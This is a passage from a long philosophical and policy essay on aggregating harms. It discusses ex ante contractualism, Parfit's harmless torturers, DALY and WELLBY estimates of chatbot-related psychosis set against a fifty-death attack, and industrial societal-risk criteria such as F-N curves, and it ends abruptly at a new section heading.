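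Consent might weaken a user's complaint. Walen (2020), in *Risks and weak aggregation*, argues that the ex ante approach suits cases where people have a duty to waive their possible complaints for the sake of others. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve doubt that a stranger in Teresa's position has to give people the gamble they prefer, even if they are rational adults who know as much as she does. Someone acting as their agent might have to. A chatbot company is arguably somewhere between a stranger and an agent. But its users can hardly consent to a risk that it has not measured or has not disclosed, and some of them are children.

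The average risk can also be much lower than the risk to a vulnerable group. Suppose only the 800,000 users with a history of psychosis are at risk. The expected number of victims is still 800, but each of these users now has a one-in-a-thousand risk, equivalent to losing about two weeks rather than 21 minutes. Nothing changes ex post, but ex ante these users may have a good complaint against a service that is harmless to the other 799.2 million.

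If the company could name the 800 victims in advance, the service would be like Vaccine 3. So the ex ante verdict depends on what the company knows, and a company could make its product look more acceptable by not finding out who the victims would be. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve say that Teresa can't justify a choice by ignorance she could easily have remedied. Frick would allow a government to skip a very expensive test. A chatbot company already has the conversations, so checking them for warning signs is comparatively cheap, though it intrudes on users' privacy.

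*Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk* (Steuwer 2021) proposes discounting complaints by the objective risk of harm instead of by the risk estimated from what people know. A user whose unrecognised illness made harm nearly certain would then have a strong complaint, whether or not the company had checked for the illness.

On its own, the ex ante view seems to allow forced medical experiments on a few randomly chosen people, since such a policy might improve everyone's prospects. Frick therefore also requires every voluntary act in a policy to be justifiable to each person at the time, and experimenting on an unwilling person isn't. Launching a chatbot might pass this test. But once the company's software flags a user whose delusions have been getting worse all week, her risk is no longer one in a million, and the company has to be able to justify to her what its chatbot says next.

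All this assumes that the users' risks are independent. The argument from full information does not apply to a one-in-a-million chance of a flaw that gravely harms all 800 million users at once, because either everyone is harmed or no one is, and the best choice depends on whether the flaw exists.

Francis describes a similar case in which all eight million New Yorkers have a one-in-ten-thousand chance of dying together and 100 Texans face certain death. On the most common versions of both views, we should save the Texans, although protecting the New Yorkers would save 800 people in expectation. Francis would discount the New Yorkers' claims by their probability but still count them as relevant, because a death is at stake on both sides. That seems right, because otherwise an assessor would have to ignore a small chance of an enormous disaster whenever a few people faced certain death.

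### Horton's corridor

Risk creates another problem for partial aggregation, the view that many moderate harms can outweigh a death but no number of headaches can. Horton argues in *Aggregation, Risk, and Reductio* (2020) that no adequate version of this view is possible. Wu presents the argument in three cases in *Aggregation and Reductio*.

In the first case, you can cure a stranger's headache by snapping your fingers, with a one-in-a-zillion chance that someone else dies. This seems fine, since people put pedestrians at slight risk when they drive to the chemist for aspirin. In the second, a snap cures a zillion headaches but is certain to kill one random person among a zillion others. Partial aggregationists think you must not snap. In the third, you walk down a corridor with a zillion buttons. Each button cures one person's headache and gives another person one ticket in a lottery with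 a zillion tickets. At the end, someone draws a ticket and kills its holder. Pressing any one button seems as acceptable as snapping in the first case, but pressing them all has the same result as snapping in the second.

Wu replies that a series of acceptable choices can be unacceptable as a whole. Suppose you have no preference between coffee and tea, and adding a dollar to either wouldn't change that. On Monday you may choose tea over coffee and a dollar, and on Tuesday coffee over tea and a dollar. You end up with one of each, when you could have had the same drinks and two dollars. You would never have chosen that if you had been offered both days' options together. Wu also shows that partial aggregation has the same difficulty even when no risk is involved, so the assumption that acceptable steps make an acceptable series may be at fault.

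Even if Wu is right, the reply is little help to a company that releases a chatbot to 800 million people. The company makes one decision that covers the whole corridor, so it is in the same position as the person in the second case.

### The harmless torturers

An example in Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) divides up pain the way Horton's corridor divides up a risk of death. As Sanchez summarises it, a thousand torturers each turn up the current on their own victim until the pain is agonising. In another version, each torturer's dial raises the current for all thousand victims, but by too little for any of them to notice. Once every torturer has turned his dial, the victims are in the same agony as in the first version, but each torturer can say that nobody felt any worse because of him.

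Parfit thought the torturers in the second version acted just as wrongly. He argued that an act can be wrong because it is one of a set of acts that together harm people, even if it makes no perceptible difference by itself. He called it a mistake in moral mathematics to consider only the effects of the particular act. Petersson notes in *The Second Mistake in Moral Mathematics* that Parfit relied mainly on cases of overdetermination, such as two people shooting a victim at the same moment when either bullet would have killed him.

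Parfit later changed his mind. In *What We Together Do*, a rough draft from 1988, he wrote that "the mistake was mine" and that we never need to appeal to the effects of what we do together. We can condemn the torturers without that appeal. If each torturer adds a thousandth of an agony to each of a thousand victims, he causes 1,000 × 1/1,000 = 1 agony in total, as much as a torturer with one victim. But this argument requires counting pain that nobody notices and adding it across people, which Taurek would reject.

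The problem also arises in real cases. Shrader-Frechette (1987), in *Parfit and Mistakes in Moral Mathematics*, applies it to the Chernobyl explosion and the Bhopal gas leak. Besides those who died or fell ill, many people there suffered effects that were supposedly slight, painless and imperceptible.

Kagan (2011), in *Do I Make a Difference?*, doubts that imperceptible changes could add up to agony. If someone asked a victim after every turn how much it hurt, the answer would have to change at some point, so at least some turns must make a difference the victim can feel. Suppose ten of the thousand turns each raise a victim's pain by one point on a ten-point scale, and the other 990 do nothing. A torturer who doesn't know whether his turn is one of the ten should expect to add 0.01 points of pain per victim. Across a thousand victims, that adds up to ten points, the equivalent of one person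 in full agony.

Julia Nefsky replied to Kagan in the same year with an objection based on vagueness. A victim who has to keep rating the pain must at some point switch from "three" to "four", but the pain may feel the same just before and just after. Similarly, if a man loses his hair one strand at a time, an observer will eventually call him bald, though no single hair made him so. So perhaps no single turn of the dial triggers a change in how the pain feels. Nefsky doesn't conclude that individual contributions are innocent, because she thinks people can have reasons to contribute, or not to, that don't depend on making a difference.

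*Apparent Vagueness and Graded Harms* (2013) defends the consequentialist side, arguing that the expected harm is much the same whether many turns each do a very small amount of harm or a few do a large amount. Budolfson (2018), in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism*, objects to relying on expected effects in this way. If a butcher throws away a few unsold chickens every week, losing one customer may only mean throwing away one more. That customer's expected effect on the number of chickens raised could then be much smaller than the average effect per customer.

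### When one developer turns every dial

Kagan and Nefsky disagree about cases where each person is one contributor among many. A company that trains a chatbot controls all of its replies, so it is more like one person turning all thousand dials. If a slightly more flattering style does imperceptible damage in each conversation and makes some users ill over a year, the decision to adopt that style caused all of that illness, and the company can't excuse itself by showing that no single reply did noticeable harm.

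The old puzzle comes up again if the company splits its decision into many small ones. Suppose it releases fifty updates in a year, and each raises the risk of grave harm by 2%, too little for its tests to detect. Together they multiply the risk by 1.02⁵⁰ ≈ 2.7, and the 800 expected victims become about 2,150. To notice the increase, the company would have to compare its newest version with one from a year earlier, not just with the previous one.

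The same problem arises when several companies affect the same people. A lonely teenager might use three chatbots, any one of which would have been enough to keep her away from her friends. Each company could then truthfully say that she would have been no better off without its product. Parfit's two gunmen could make the same claim, since either shot alone would have killed their victim. A regulator can change the outcome by setting one rule for all three companies, even where no single company can.

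## Counting suffering in healthy years lost

The calculation for a service with 800 million users assumed that each victim of permanent psychosis loses the equivalent of forty good years. The standard public-health unit for such losses is the disability-adjusted life year (DALY), which equals one year of healthy life lost to death or illness. An assessor can use DALYs to compare an attack that kills people with a chatbot that makes them ill, provided it makes sense to add up harms to different people.

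### How to calculate a DALY

DALYs = years of life lost + years lived with disability

years of life lost = deaths × remaining life expectancy

years lived with disability = people ill × disability weight × years of illness

"Disability" here means any loss of health, however short. The disability weight runs from 0 for full health to 1 for a state as bad as death. If a woman spends two years in severe depression, which has a weight of 0.658, and later dies thirty years early from another cause, she loses 2 × 0.658 + 30 ≈ 31.3 DALYs.

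When someone has two illnesses at once, their combined weight is less than the sum of the two weights. Weights of 0.5 and 0.4 leave 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 of full health, so the combined weight is 0.7 rather than 0.9. This removes some of the double counting that makes people wary of a separate category for suffering, but only where both harms are illnesses.

The best-known DALY figures come from the Global Burden of Disease study, which covers 204 countries and territories. Hay, Ong and colleagues (2025), in *Burden of 375 diseases and injuries, risk-attributable burden of 88 risk factors*, put the 2023 world total at 2.80 billion DALYs. Mental disorders account for 171 million of these, according to *Updated trends in the global prevalence and burden of mental disorders, 1990–2023* (2026). Almost none of that burden comes from deaths. The study attributes only 237 deaths to mental disorders, all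 from anorexia, because it counts suicides under injuries.

So an assessor who counted deaths would have missed nearly all of this illness, but one who counted DALYs would have ranked mental disorders fifth among the 22 broad groups of causes. This gives some support to the view that existing methods can handle mass suffering.

### Where the weights come from

*Common values in assessing health outcomes from disease and injury* (Salomon, Vos and colleagues, 2012) surveyed 13,902 people in Bangladesh, Indonesia, Peru, Tanzania and the United States, and another 16,328 online. The researchers described two imaginary people to each respondent in a few dozen words and asked which one was healthier. *Disability weights for the Global Burden of Disease 2013 study* (Salomon, Haagsma and colleagues, 2015) added 30,660 respondents from four European countries.

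In these comparisons, respondents chose which of two people was healthier, without rating how bad either condition was. The researchers inferred that from how much respondents disagreed. If respondents split evenly, the two conditions are about equally bad. If 84% pick the same person, the statistical model puts the conditions one unit apart, and if 98% do, about two units.

That gives distances between illnesses but doesn't place death on the same scale. To do that, the researchers asked some of the online respondents to compare health programmes. Someone who thinks preventing 2,000 cases of a lifelong illness does as much good as preventing 1,000 deaths in effect gives the illness a weight of 0.5.

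Every comparison between illness and death depends on those programme questions, and they are the weakest part of the method. Only one of the four versions of the online survey included them, and 93% of the online respondents had higher education. The Europeans' answers to similar questions did not appear valid, so the 2015 study kept using the earlier answers.

These are the weights for the conditions that matter most here, with Korean values from *Estimation of Years Lived with Disability Using a Prevalence-Based Approach* where it gives them:

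| Condition | Weight | 95% interval | Korean weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anxiety disorder, mild | 0.030 | 0.018–0.046 | |
| Anxiety disorder, severe | 0.523 | 0.362–0.677 | |
| Depression, mild | 0.145 | 0.099–0.209 | 0.551 |
| Depression, severe | 0.658 | 0.477–0.807 | 0.838 |
| Manic episode | 0.492 | 0.341–0.646 | 0.658 |
| Schizophrenia, residual state | 0.588 | 0.411–0.754 | 0.742 |
| Schizophrenia, acute state | 0.778 | 0.606–0.900 | 0.836 |

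The 2023 burden study still relies on the same surveys. Acute schizophrenia has the highest disability weight of the 235 conditions in the 2015 list, and researchers usually use it to represent acute psychosis. The Korean weight for mild depression is almost four times the international one, so the weights depend heavily on whom researchers ask and how.

The weight also depends on how a condition is described. The weight for complete hearing loss rose from 0.033 to 0.215 when the researchers added to its description that the person has trouble communicating and relating to others. If isolation makes that much difference, an assessor who leaves it out of the description of a chatbot's harm could get a figure several times too low.

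A more basic problem is that respondents judged health, not suffering. A manic episode has a weight of 0.492, even though the person may feel wonderful. The surveys also described two people dying of cancer or organ failure. The one in constant pain has a weight of 0.569, and the one who takes strong medication to avoid pain has a weight of 0.540. By this measure, relieving a dying person's constant pain does slightly less good than curing a mild anxiety disorder for the same length of time.

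### Fifty deaths and 560,000 users

OpenAI estimated that about 560,000 people a week showed possible signs of psychosis or mania in their ChatGPT conversations in 2025. Suppose we compare the harm to these users with the harm from an AI-assisted attack that kills fifty people. Everything else in the example is an illustrative assumption.

Each person killed would have had another 45 healthy years, so the attack costs 50 × 45 = 2,250 DALYs. The chatbot makes a share *c* of the 560,000 users acutely psychotic for eight weeks, and without it they would have been well:

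DALYs = 560,000 × *c* × 8/52 × 0.778 ≈ 67,000 × *c*

The chatbot causes about 670 DALYs if *c* is 1%, less than a third of the attack's total, and about 6,700 if *c* is 10%, three times as many as the attack. The totals are equal when *c* is 3.4%.

Nobody knows what *c* is. *Chatbots are ‘constantly validating everything’ even when you’re suicidal* (Gioino, 2026) reports Danish research which found that chatbot use may worsen delusions and mania in people with mental illness. That makes a value above zero more plausible, but we can't tell from it whether *c* is 1% or 10%. The uncertainty in the disability weight matters much less, because using either end of its interval moves the break-even share only to 2.9% or 4.3%.

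Two other assumptions do affect the result. The first is that the users would otherwise have been well. If they already had a chronic illness like the residual state of schizophrenia, the chatbot caused only the difference in disability weight, 0.778 − 0.588 = 0.190.

The second assumption is that the harm happens once. OpenAI's figure is weekly, and a chatbot's effect may be ongoing. If the chatbot causes 5,600 people to be acutely ill at any given time during the year, with new people falling ill as others recover, the total is 5,600 × 0.778 ≈ 4,360 DALYs.

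| Assumption | DALYs if *c* = 1% | DALYs if *c* = 10% | Share that equals fifty deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well before, ill for eight weeks | 670 | 6,700 | 3.4% |
| Chronically ill before, worse for eight weeks | 164 | 1,640 | 13.7% |
| Well before, same number ill all year | 4,360 | 43,600 | 0.5% |

An assessor could therefore rank either harm first without making an arithmetic error. All these figures are also for an attack that is certain to happen. If it had a one-in-ten chance of happening this year, its expected loss would be 225 DALYs, and a tenth of each share in the last column would match it.

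### Attempts to estimate harm from AI

As of the end of 2026, nobody seems to have published an estimate of AI's total harm in DALYs. The closest work is *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026), which sets out how to estimate the amount of a given harm and the number of people exposed to it. Assessors use an authoritative figure if there is one. Otherwise they calculate a figure from proxies or, if they have none, ask an expert for a plausible range. The harm already recorded in public incident databases provides a minimum.

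The method works for some harms, such as fraud with cloned voices, where an assessor can estimate how many people are exposed by combining census data on age with survey data on scams. For most types of harm, however, nobody outside the companies knows how many people use a system or how many conversations they have with it. Under the framework, an assessor may validly find that the evidence does not support even an order-of-magnitude estimate. In the psychosis example, such an estimate would distinguish 1% from 10%.

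*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) defines six levels of severity in deaths and works out equivalent levels for financial losses and lost jobs. An assessor could use the scale to compare lost jobs with deaths, but it has no measure of distress. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that people might tolerate quite different risks if they measured quality of life instead of lives lost, but it doesn't attempt that measurement.

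### What DALYs leave out

The Global Burden of Disease study counts a mental disorder only if the person broadly meets the standard diagnostic criteria. Suppose the hypothetical chatbot leaves 60,000 users sleeping badly and feeling anxious for a year. The study's method would count no harm if all of them fell just short of the criteria for a mild anxiety disorder, but if they all just met the criteria, it would count 60,000 × 0.030 = 1,800 DALYs, as much as forty deaths with 45 years of life lost in each.

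The attack that injures 60 people in a day shows how large that gap is. Even if every victim has a severe chest injury (disability weight 0.369) for three months, the total is only about 5.5 DALYs. Measured in DALYs, the chatbot's harm is more than 300 times as large as the attack's if its users meet the diagnostic threshold, and zero if they fall short of it.

Humiliation doesn't count either, unless it makes someone ill. A Dutch father whom officials wrongly treated as a cheat would add nothing to the total if he stayed healthy, however ashamed he felt. Salomon and his colleagues left such things out on purpose, because they wanted to measure loss of health rather than welfare. One reason was that welfare depends on circumstances. The same illness can ruin one family but only inconvenience another that has good insurance.

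DALYs also leave out animals. Because no disability weight can exceed 1, an hour of torture can't count for more than the loss of one healthy hour.

### Well-being years and the price of a life

The well-being-adjusted life year, or WELLBY, does not require a diagnosis. One WELLBY is a one-point change in one person's life satisfaction, on a scale from 0 to 10, for one year. HACT's *Measuring life satisfaction* explains that the UK Treasury values it at £13,000, with a range from £10,000 to £16,000. According to the Treasury's *Wellbeing guidance for appraisal background paper reviewing methods and approaches*, the upper figure comes from research on what people would pay for more life satisfaction. The lower figure is meant to be consistent with the value the government already puts on health.

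The Regulatory Policy Committee's *How should government choose between different life saving policy options* (2025) puts that existing value at £70,000 for a quality-adjusted life year (QALY), which is a year in full health. At the lower figure of £10,000 per WELLBY, a healthy year is therefore worth seven WELLBYs. The fifty deaths then amount to a loss of 2,250 × 7 = 15,750 WELLBYs. If the 60,000 chatbot users each lost half a point for a year, they would lose 30,000 WELLBYs, nearly twice as much, even though their harm scores zero in DALYs.

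By the same standard, the Dutch payment of €500 for each half-year of distress looks small, at less than a tenth of what the Treasury would assign to a one-point drop. However, compensating victims and appraising policies are different tasks.

WELLBYs also have problems. The Treasury's conversion is linear, so a fall from 8 to 7 counts as much as one from 3 to 2. A person already at 1 can fall only one more point. Someone in agony for a few hours each month may still report being fairly satisfied with life as a whole.

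Governments also put a money value on preventing a death, usually based on what people would pay for a small reduction in risk. If 100,000 people would each pay £20 to lower their chance of dying by one in 100,000, they would pay £2 million in total to prevent one expected death. Preventing fifty deaths would then be worth £100 million. Valuing the 45 healthy years each victim lost at £70,000 a year instead gives £157.5 million for the same fifty deaths.

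If an assessor values the attack at £100 million but the psychoses at £70,000 per healthy year, the break-even share falls from 3.4% to 2.1%. The price of a death is useful for decisions about road barriers, but it excludes distress. Anyone comparing the two harms therefore has to use a second unit, and the conversion rate between the units affects the answer.

### Recording hours of pain

The Welfare Footprint Institute, which studies animal welfare, postpones the question of exchange rates and estimates how many hours an animal spends at each of four intensities of pain: annoying, hurtful, disabling and excruciating. In *Quantifying Pain in Laying Hens* (2021), Cynthia Schuck-Paim and Wladimir Alonso estimated that keeping a hen in a cage-free aviary instead of a conventional cage spares her at least 275 hours of disabling pain and about 2,300 hours of hurtful pain. They inferred the intensities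 from behaviour, physiology and drug effects.

An assessor could keep the same kind of record for people. Unlike a single total, it would show whether a chatbot's harm consists of many mildly bad evenings or a few weeks of terror. But the assessor would still have to judge how much worse one intensity of pain is than another. If one policy would spare a patient ten hours of excruciating pain and another would spare 1,000 people 100 hours of hurtful pain each, the record would show 10 excruciating hours against 100,000 hurtful ones. The first policy is better only if an excruciating hour is more than 10,000 times as bad as a hurtful one.

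### How bad the worst suffering is

Some researchers think ratios that large are realistic. In *The Heavy-Tailed Valence Hypothesis* (2023), Andrés Gómez-Emilsson and Chris Percy argued that the intensity of human pleasure and pain varies by a factor of at least a hundred. On a scale from 0 to 10, taken literally, a 10 is only ten times as intense as a 1. If Gómez-Emilsson and Percy are right, people use the top few numbers for a very wide range of experiences, and averaging their answers would greatly underestimate the worst cases.

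Their evidence includes a pilot survey in which 97 adults recalled their most intense and second most intense experiences of pain and pleasure. More than half said that the first was at least twice as intense as the second. If many experiences came close to a maximum intensity, the top two should usually be about equally intense. One would expect large gaps at the top if most pains were moderate and a few were enormous, as with earthquakes.

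Cluster headaches, which cause attacks of severe pain around one eye, are often used as an example. Mark Burish and colleagues (2021) surveyed 1,604 patients, who rated the attacks at 9.7 out of 10 on average and childbirth at 7.2. This may mean that a cluster headache is about a third worse than childbirth. But it could also be ten times worse, since patients who wanted to express that would have had to rate childbirth at about 1, which few people would do. The list of disability weights includes migraine (0.441) but not cluster headaches, so it doesn't show which reading is right.

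The method behind those weights couldn't detect a very large ratio anyway. It estimates how much worse off one person is than another from how much respondents disagree about which of the two is worse off. Once nearly all respondents agree, their answers can't show whether the difference is tenfold or a thousandfold.

QALY scales already allow for states worse than being dead, which they score below 0. In a British valuation that Paul Dolan published in 1997, the worst state on a standard health questionnaire scored −0.594, which corresponds to a disability weight of about 1.6. Even that weight wouldn't reverse the comparison with fifty deaths if the chatbot made 1% of the users worse for eight weeks, because the weight for acute psychosis would have to be above 2.6.

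The case for a weight that high rests mostly on people's memories, which are a poor guide to intensity. Donald Redelmeier and Daniel Kahneman (1996) had colonoscopy patients rate their pain every minute and then judge the whole procedure afterwards. The later judgements reflected the pain at its worst and in the last few minutes, and hardly depended on how long the procedure had lasted. It is also unclear what people mean by "twice as intense". Almost anyone can say which of two pains was worse, but some of the 97 adults may have said "twice" when they only meant that one was much more intense.

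Comparing different people's reports is harder still. Two patients may both rate their pain 10, though one can imagine nothing worse than a broken arm and the other has had cluster headaches. People who have suffered extremely probably use the scale differently from everyone else, so these differences would not cancel out in a large sample, as random ones largely would. After her first cluster headache, a woman might lower her rating of an old fracture from 8 to 4, though her memory of the fracture hasn't changed.

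A nurse can still give morphine to a burn patient before seeing to a sprained ankle, because she only needs to know who is worse off. But someone choosing between preventing fifty deaths and preventing 5,600 psychoses needs to know how bad a psychosis is compared with a death, and existing surveys cannot reliably distinguish a weight of 0.8 from one of 3.

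## How industrial safety treats accidents with many deaths

In DALYs, fifty deaths in one explosion count the same as fifty deaths in separate car crashes. But for decades, regulators of chemical plants and dams have often assessed accidents with many deaths separately from other risks. Industrial safety is therefore the best-established precedent for a category of harm based on scale.

### Individual risk and societal risk

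Individual risk is the chance that a hazard kills one particular person in a year. Assessors usually calculate it for an imaginary person at a fixed spot, such as the nearest house. Societal risk is the chance that a single accident kills many people.

Suppose a chlorine tank has a 1 in 100,000 chance each year of releasing a cloud that kills everyone in the next street. Each resident's individual risk is 1 in 100,000 a year, whether five people live there or 500. If a developer builds flats on the street, the societal risk rises, although the existing residents are in no more danger.

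Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), set out guideline limits for both in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001). For members of the public, an individual risk of death above 1 in 10,000 a year is unacceptable, and a risk below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable. Each person near the chlorine tank faces a risk well below the upper limit. That risk doesn't depend on how many other people live nearby, so taking all 500 neighbours into account requires a second measure.

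### The F-N curve

That measure is usually the F-N curve, which plots how often accidents kill *N* or more people (*F*) against *N*. Imagine a plant where three kinds of accident are possible:

| Accident | Deaths | Frequency |
|---|---|---|
| Leak | 2 | Once in 500 years |
| Fire | 20 | Once in 10,000 years |
| Toxic cloud | 200 | Once in a million years |

Each point on the curve adds up all accidents of at least that size:

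*F*(2) = 0.002 + 0.0001 + 0.000001 = 0.002101 a year

*F*(20) = 0.0001 + 0.000001 = 0.000101 a year

*F*(200) = 0.000001 a year

The expected number of deaths is 0.0062 a year, or about one every 160 years. The curve shows that a single accident at the plant could kill 200 people, which can't be seen from the expected number alone.

The British criterion is a single point on such a graph. HSE regards the risk from a major industrial site as intolerable if the chance of an accident that kills 50 or more people exceeds 1 in 5,000 a year. The imaginary plant easily meets the criterion, since the chance of its only accident of that size is 1 in a million a year.

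The number comes from a political judgement more than from theory. In the 1970s and 1980s, officials studied the refineries and chemical stores on Canvey Island, in the Thames estuary. Parliament discussed the results and, after improvements, ministers judged the remaining risk just tolerable. HSE based its criterion on that judgement, and warned that the criterion might not be valid for very different risks, such as a burst dam or a crush in a sports stadium.

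The Dutch criterion is a line:

*F* = 0.001 / *N*²

Gemeente Rotterdam's *Beleidsregel groepsrisicoverantwoording* (2026), the city's policy on such risks, gives three points on this line. An accident with 10 or more deaths should happen no more than once in 100,000 years, one with 100 or more deaths no more than once in 10 million years, and one with 1,000 or more no more than once in a billion years. At 20 deaths, the line is at 0.0000025 a year and the imaginary plant is at 0.000101, about 40 times as high.

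At 50 deaths, the Dutch line is 500 times as strict as the British criterion. The practical difference is smaller, because a British plant within the limit must still reduce its risks unless the cost would be grossly disproportionate, and a Dutch authority can approve a plant above the line.

### Two plants with equal expected deaths

Now suppose one plant kills one person every 1,000 years and another kills 100 people every 100,000 years.

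| | Plant A | Plant B |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths per accident | 1 | 100 |
| Accidents per year | 0.001 | 0.00001 |
| Expected deaths per year | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Dutch line, accidents per year | 0.001 | 0.0000001 |
| Frequency divided by the Dutch line | 1 | 100 |

Plant A just meets the formula and Plant B exceeds it a hundredfold, although on average they kill equally many people. (Strictly, the Dutch rule starts at ten deaths. A plant that kills ten people every 100,000 years and one that kills 1,000 every 10 million years give the same contrast within its range.)

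The contrast comes from the *N*² in the formula. A plant meets the line if *F* × *N*² is at most 0.001, so one accident with 100 deaths weighs as much as 10,000 accidents with one death each. This rule, used in practice, gives extra weight to the number of people harmed together (*s* × *n*ᵃ with *a* = 2), so someone has to decide what counts as one harm. Regulators do this by convention. HSE treats everything that one company controls on one site as a single activity, and the Dutch assess roads, railways and pipelines by the kilometre. Chatbots have no agreed equivalent of the site boundary.

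The British approach gives large accidents no such bonus. Its criterion is only one point, but HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, instructions for inspectors that it has since withdrawn, extended the point into a line with a slope of −1. In other words, an accident with ten times as many deaths should be ten times as rare:

*F* = 0.01 / *N*

Plants A and B are both at exactly a tenth of this line. The British regulator therefore counts large accidents separately and applies a separate test to them, but it doesn't treat a death as morally worse because others died at the same time.

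Dam engineers have mostly made the same choice. The US Bureau of Reclamation, which runs many of the large dams in the American West, uses a guideline limit of 0.001 expected deaths a year. A dam whose failure would kill 1,000 people should therefore fail less than once in a million years. The Dutch formula would require less than once in a billion. Australia's 2003 dam guidelines were even less strict for the largest disasters. For existing dams, the permitted probability of failure stopped falling once a failure would kill 100 people, largely because engineers can't credibly demonstrate much smaller probabilities.

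### What the criteria mean today

Both countries still use their criteria, but neither applies them as a simple pass-or-fail test. HSE's 2001 document is now in the National Archives, but HSE still relies on its framework for decisions and says it has no intention of changing the principles (HSE, 2025). In guidance it has since withdrawn, HSE stated that inspectors did not enforce reductions in purely societal risks. It also told them to prefer expected deaths as a measure, because researchers had recently questioned giving extra mathematical weight to large accidents.

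*Understanding Major Hazard Human Harm Risk Assessment (MHHHRA) for COMAH*, by Neilson and Nicholls, describes a guideline that British industry and HSE planned to publish in 2026. The guideline keeps the F-N curve and HSE's criteria, and makes sure assessors consider serious injuries as well as deaths.

A new Environment Act took effect in the Netherlands in January 2024. *Impact van de Omgevingswet op externe veiligheid*, written before then by NIPV, the Dutch institute for public safety, explains that the act replaces the old test of societal risk with mapped zones in which a fire, explosion or toxic cloud could endanger people indoors. The line from the old test remains as a reference value. In Rotterdam, if a new plant exceeds the line, its risk must be calculated again with additional safety measures, and the developer is expected to look for the lowest-risk design. If the plant still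 exceeds the line, the authority decides whether the risk is acceptable.

### Reasons for the extra weight

The Dutch limit on the risk of accidents with many deaths exists to prevent social disruption. Two hundred burn victims in one night would overwhelm a region's hospitals, much as the backlog of claims overwhelmed the Dutch compensation offices.

HSE puts more emphasis on trust. After a disaster, people may lose confidence in the company, the regulator and the government, even if the precautions were very good and the accident was very unlikely. UKOPA (2025), guidance from an association of British pipeline operators, cites the 1999 Ladbroke Grove train collision, which killed about thirty people. The collision led to a public inquiry, doubts about the rail industry and its regulator, and large costs for HSE.

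Some losses are also impossible to recover from. In February 1972 a coal company's waste dam burst above Buffalo Creek, a valley in West Virginia. The flood killed 125 people and left about 4,000 of the valley's 5,000 residents homeless. In *Everything in Its Path* (1976), the sociologist Kai Erikson described survivors who had lost the neighbours they would have turned to in grief, and who stayed numb and disoriented long afterwards. If the valley had instead lost one person a year for 125 years, it would have remained a community.

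These reasons all concern further harm that comes with the deaths, much of it suffering among survivors. If assessors count that harm, a plain sum already includes it. Squaring the number of deaths is a crude substitute for counting it, and doing both would count some of the harm twice.

### Objections to counting deaths

Most proposals in the early 1980s made the social cost of an accident a function of *N*ᵃ, where *N* is the number of deaths and *a* is usually above 1. *Modeling the Societal Impact of Fatal Accidents* (1984), by Paul Slovic, Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff, drew on several empirical studies to argue that no function of the number of deaths was justified, because people also react to what they infer from an accident about the future. The partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 killed nobody at the time, but it led to expensive new regulation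 and hardened opposition to nuclear power. A train crash with dozens of deaths may change very little if everyone thinks they understand why it happened.

If they are right, squaring the death toll is a poor way to predict disruption or loss of trust. Their argument also implies that a harm that kills no one can disrupt a society, and a regulator using an F-N curve would miss such a harm.

In *Equity and Public Risk* (1980), the economist and decision analyst Ralph Keeney had found a different problem. Spreading independent risks more equally makes the worst outcome more likely, so a regulator can't always have both fairness and fewer large accidents. Suppose a job is certain to kill a worker who does it alone. If two workers share it, each has an independent 50% chance of dying. The expected number of deaths is still one, and sharing seems fairer, but there is now a 25% chance that both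 die (and a 25% chance that neither does).

### Whether the public wants it

There is only weak survey evidence that the public is especially averse to large accidents, though regulators have often assumed so. Michael Jones-Lee and Graham Loomes (1995) asked people in London about deaths on the Underground. Most did not think that a given number of deaths in one accident was worse than the same number in separate accidents. Respondents did value Underground safety about 50% more than road safety, but this was because passengers have so little control over their own safety rather than because of the size of the accidents.

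Christoph Rheinberger (2010) gave members of the public and experts on natural hazards choices between risks that involved 1 to 100 deaths. Neither group gave extra weight to rare, large accidents. The choices were hypothetical, though, and people who weigh such risks calmly may still react strongly after a real disaster, and a minister may have to resign over it.

The answers also depend on wording. In a 1981 experiment, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described a disease that was expected to kill 600 people. When participants chose between 400 certain deaths and a gamble with a one-third chance of no deaths and a two-thirds chance of 600 deaths, 78% chose the gamble. When the same options were described in terms of lives saved, 72% chose the certain outcome. The Many Labs project (Klein and colleagues, 2014) repeated the experiment with more than 6,000 people in 36 samples and found an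 effect about half as large.

So people can appear averse to the largest death toll or willing to risk it, depending on how the researcher describes the same numbers. That makes it hard to derive any exponent for *N* from public opinion.

### Psychophysical numbing

Other experiments suggest that concern grows more slowly than the number of victims, which would mean an exponent below 1. Psychologists call this psychophysical numbing, by analogy with the senses, since one more candle is harder to notice in a bright room than in a dark one. If concern grew with the square root of the number of victims, for example, 10,000 victims would cause only ten times as much concern as 100, or a tenth as much per victim.

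David Fetherstonhaugh, Slovic and colleagues tested this in *Insensitivity to the Value of Human Life* (1997). In one study, participants judged programmes that would each provide clean water and save 4,500 lives in a refugee camp in Rwanda. They rated a programme more favourably if the camp held 11,000 people than if it held 250,000.

In another study, participants decided how many lives a medical research institute would have to save to deserve a grant of $10 million. The median answer was 9,000 if the disease killed 15,000 people a year and 100,000 if it killed 290,000. Someone who valued every life equally would have given the same answer both times.

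These results may reflect proportions more than numbness. Saving 4,500 people would save 41% of the smaller camp but under 2% of the larger one, and people like to solve most of a problem. Proportions don't fully explain the results, though, because 9,000 out of 15,000 is 60%, and 60% of 290,000 would be 174,000. Most people seem to give some weight to both the share of people saved and the number saved.

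Attempts to replicate these findings have had mixed results at best. Ignazio Ziano and colleagues repeated the refugee-camp study in *Numbing or Sensitization?* (2021) and did not find the effect consistently. Related findings about single victims have replicated less well. Deborah Small, George Loewenstein and Slovic (2007) reported that people gave an average of $2.38 to a named hungry girl but $1.14 after reading statistics about millions. When Maximilian Maier and colleagues repeated the experiment with about 1,000 participants, they found practically no difference. Tehila Kogut and Ilana Ritov ran the Israeli experiment, part of the same line of research, in which one sick child attracted more money than eight. An attempt to replicate another of their studies also failed.

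It would therefore be unwise to rely heavily on numbing, but even the sceptical results give no reason to think that people's concern grows in proportion to numbers in the millions. Without doing the arithmetic, few people could say how much worse it is for 1.8 million users to be distressed than 1.2 million, which is a reason for assessors to do the arithmetic.

### Many deaths in one go

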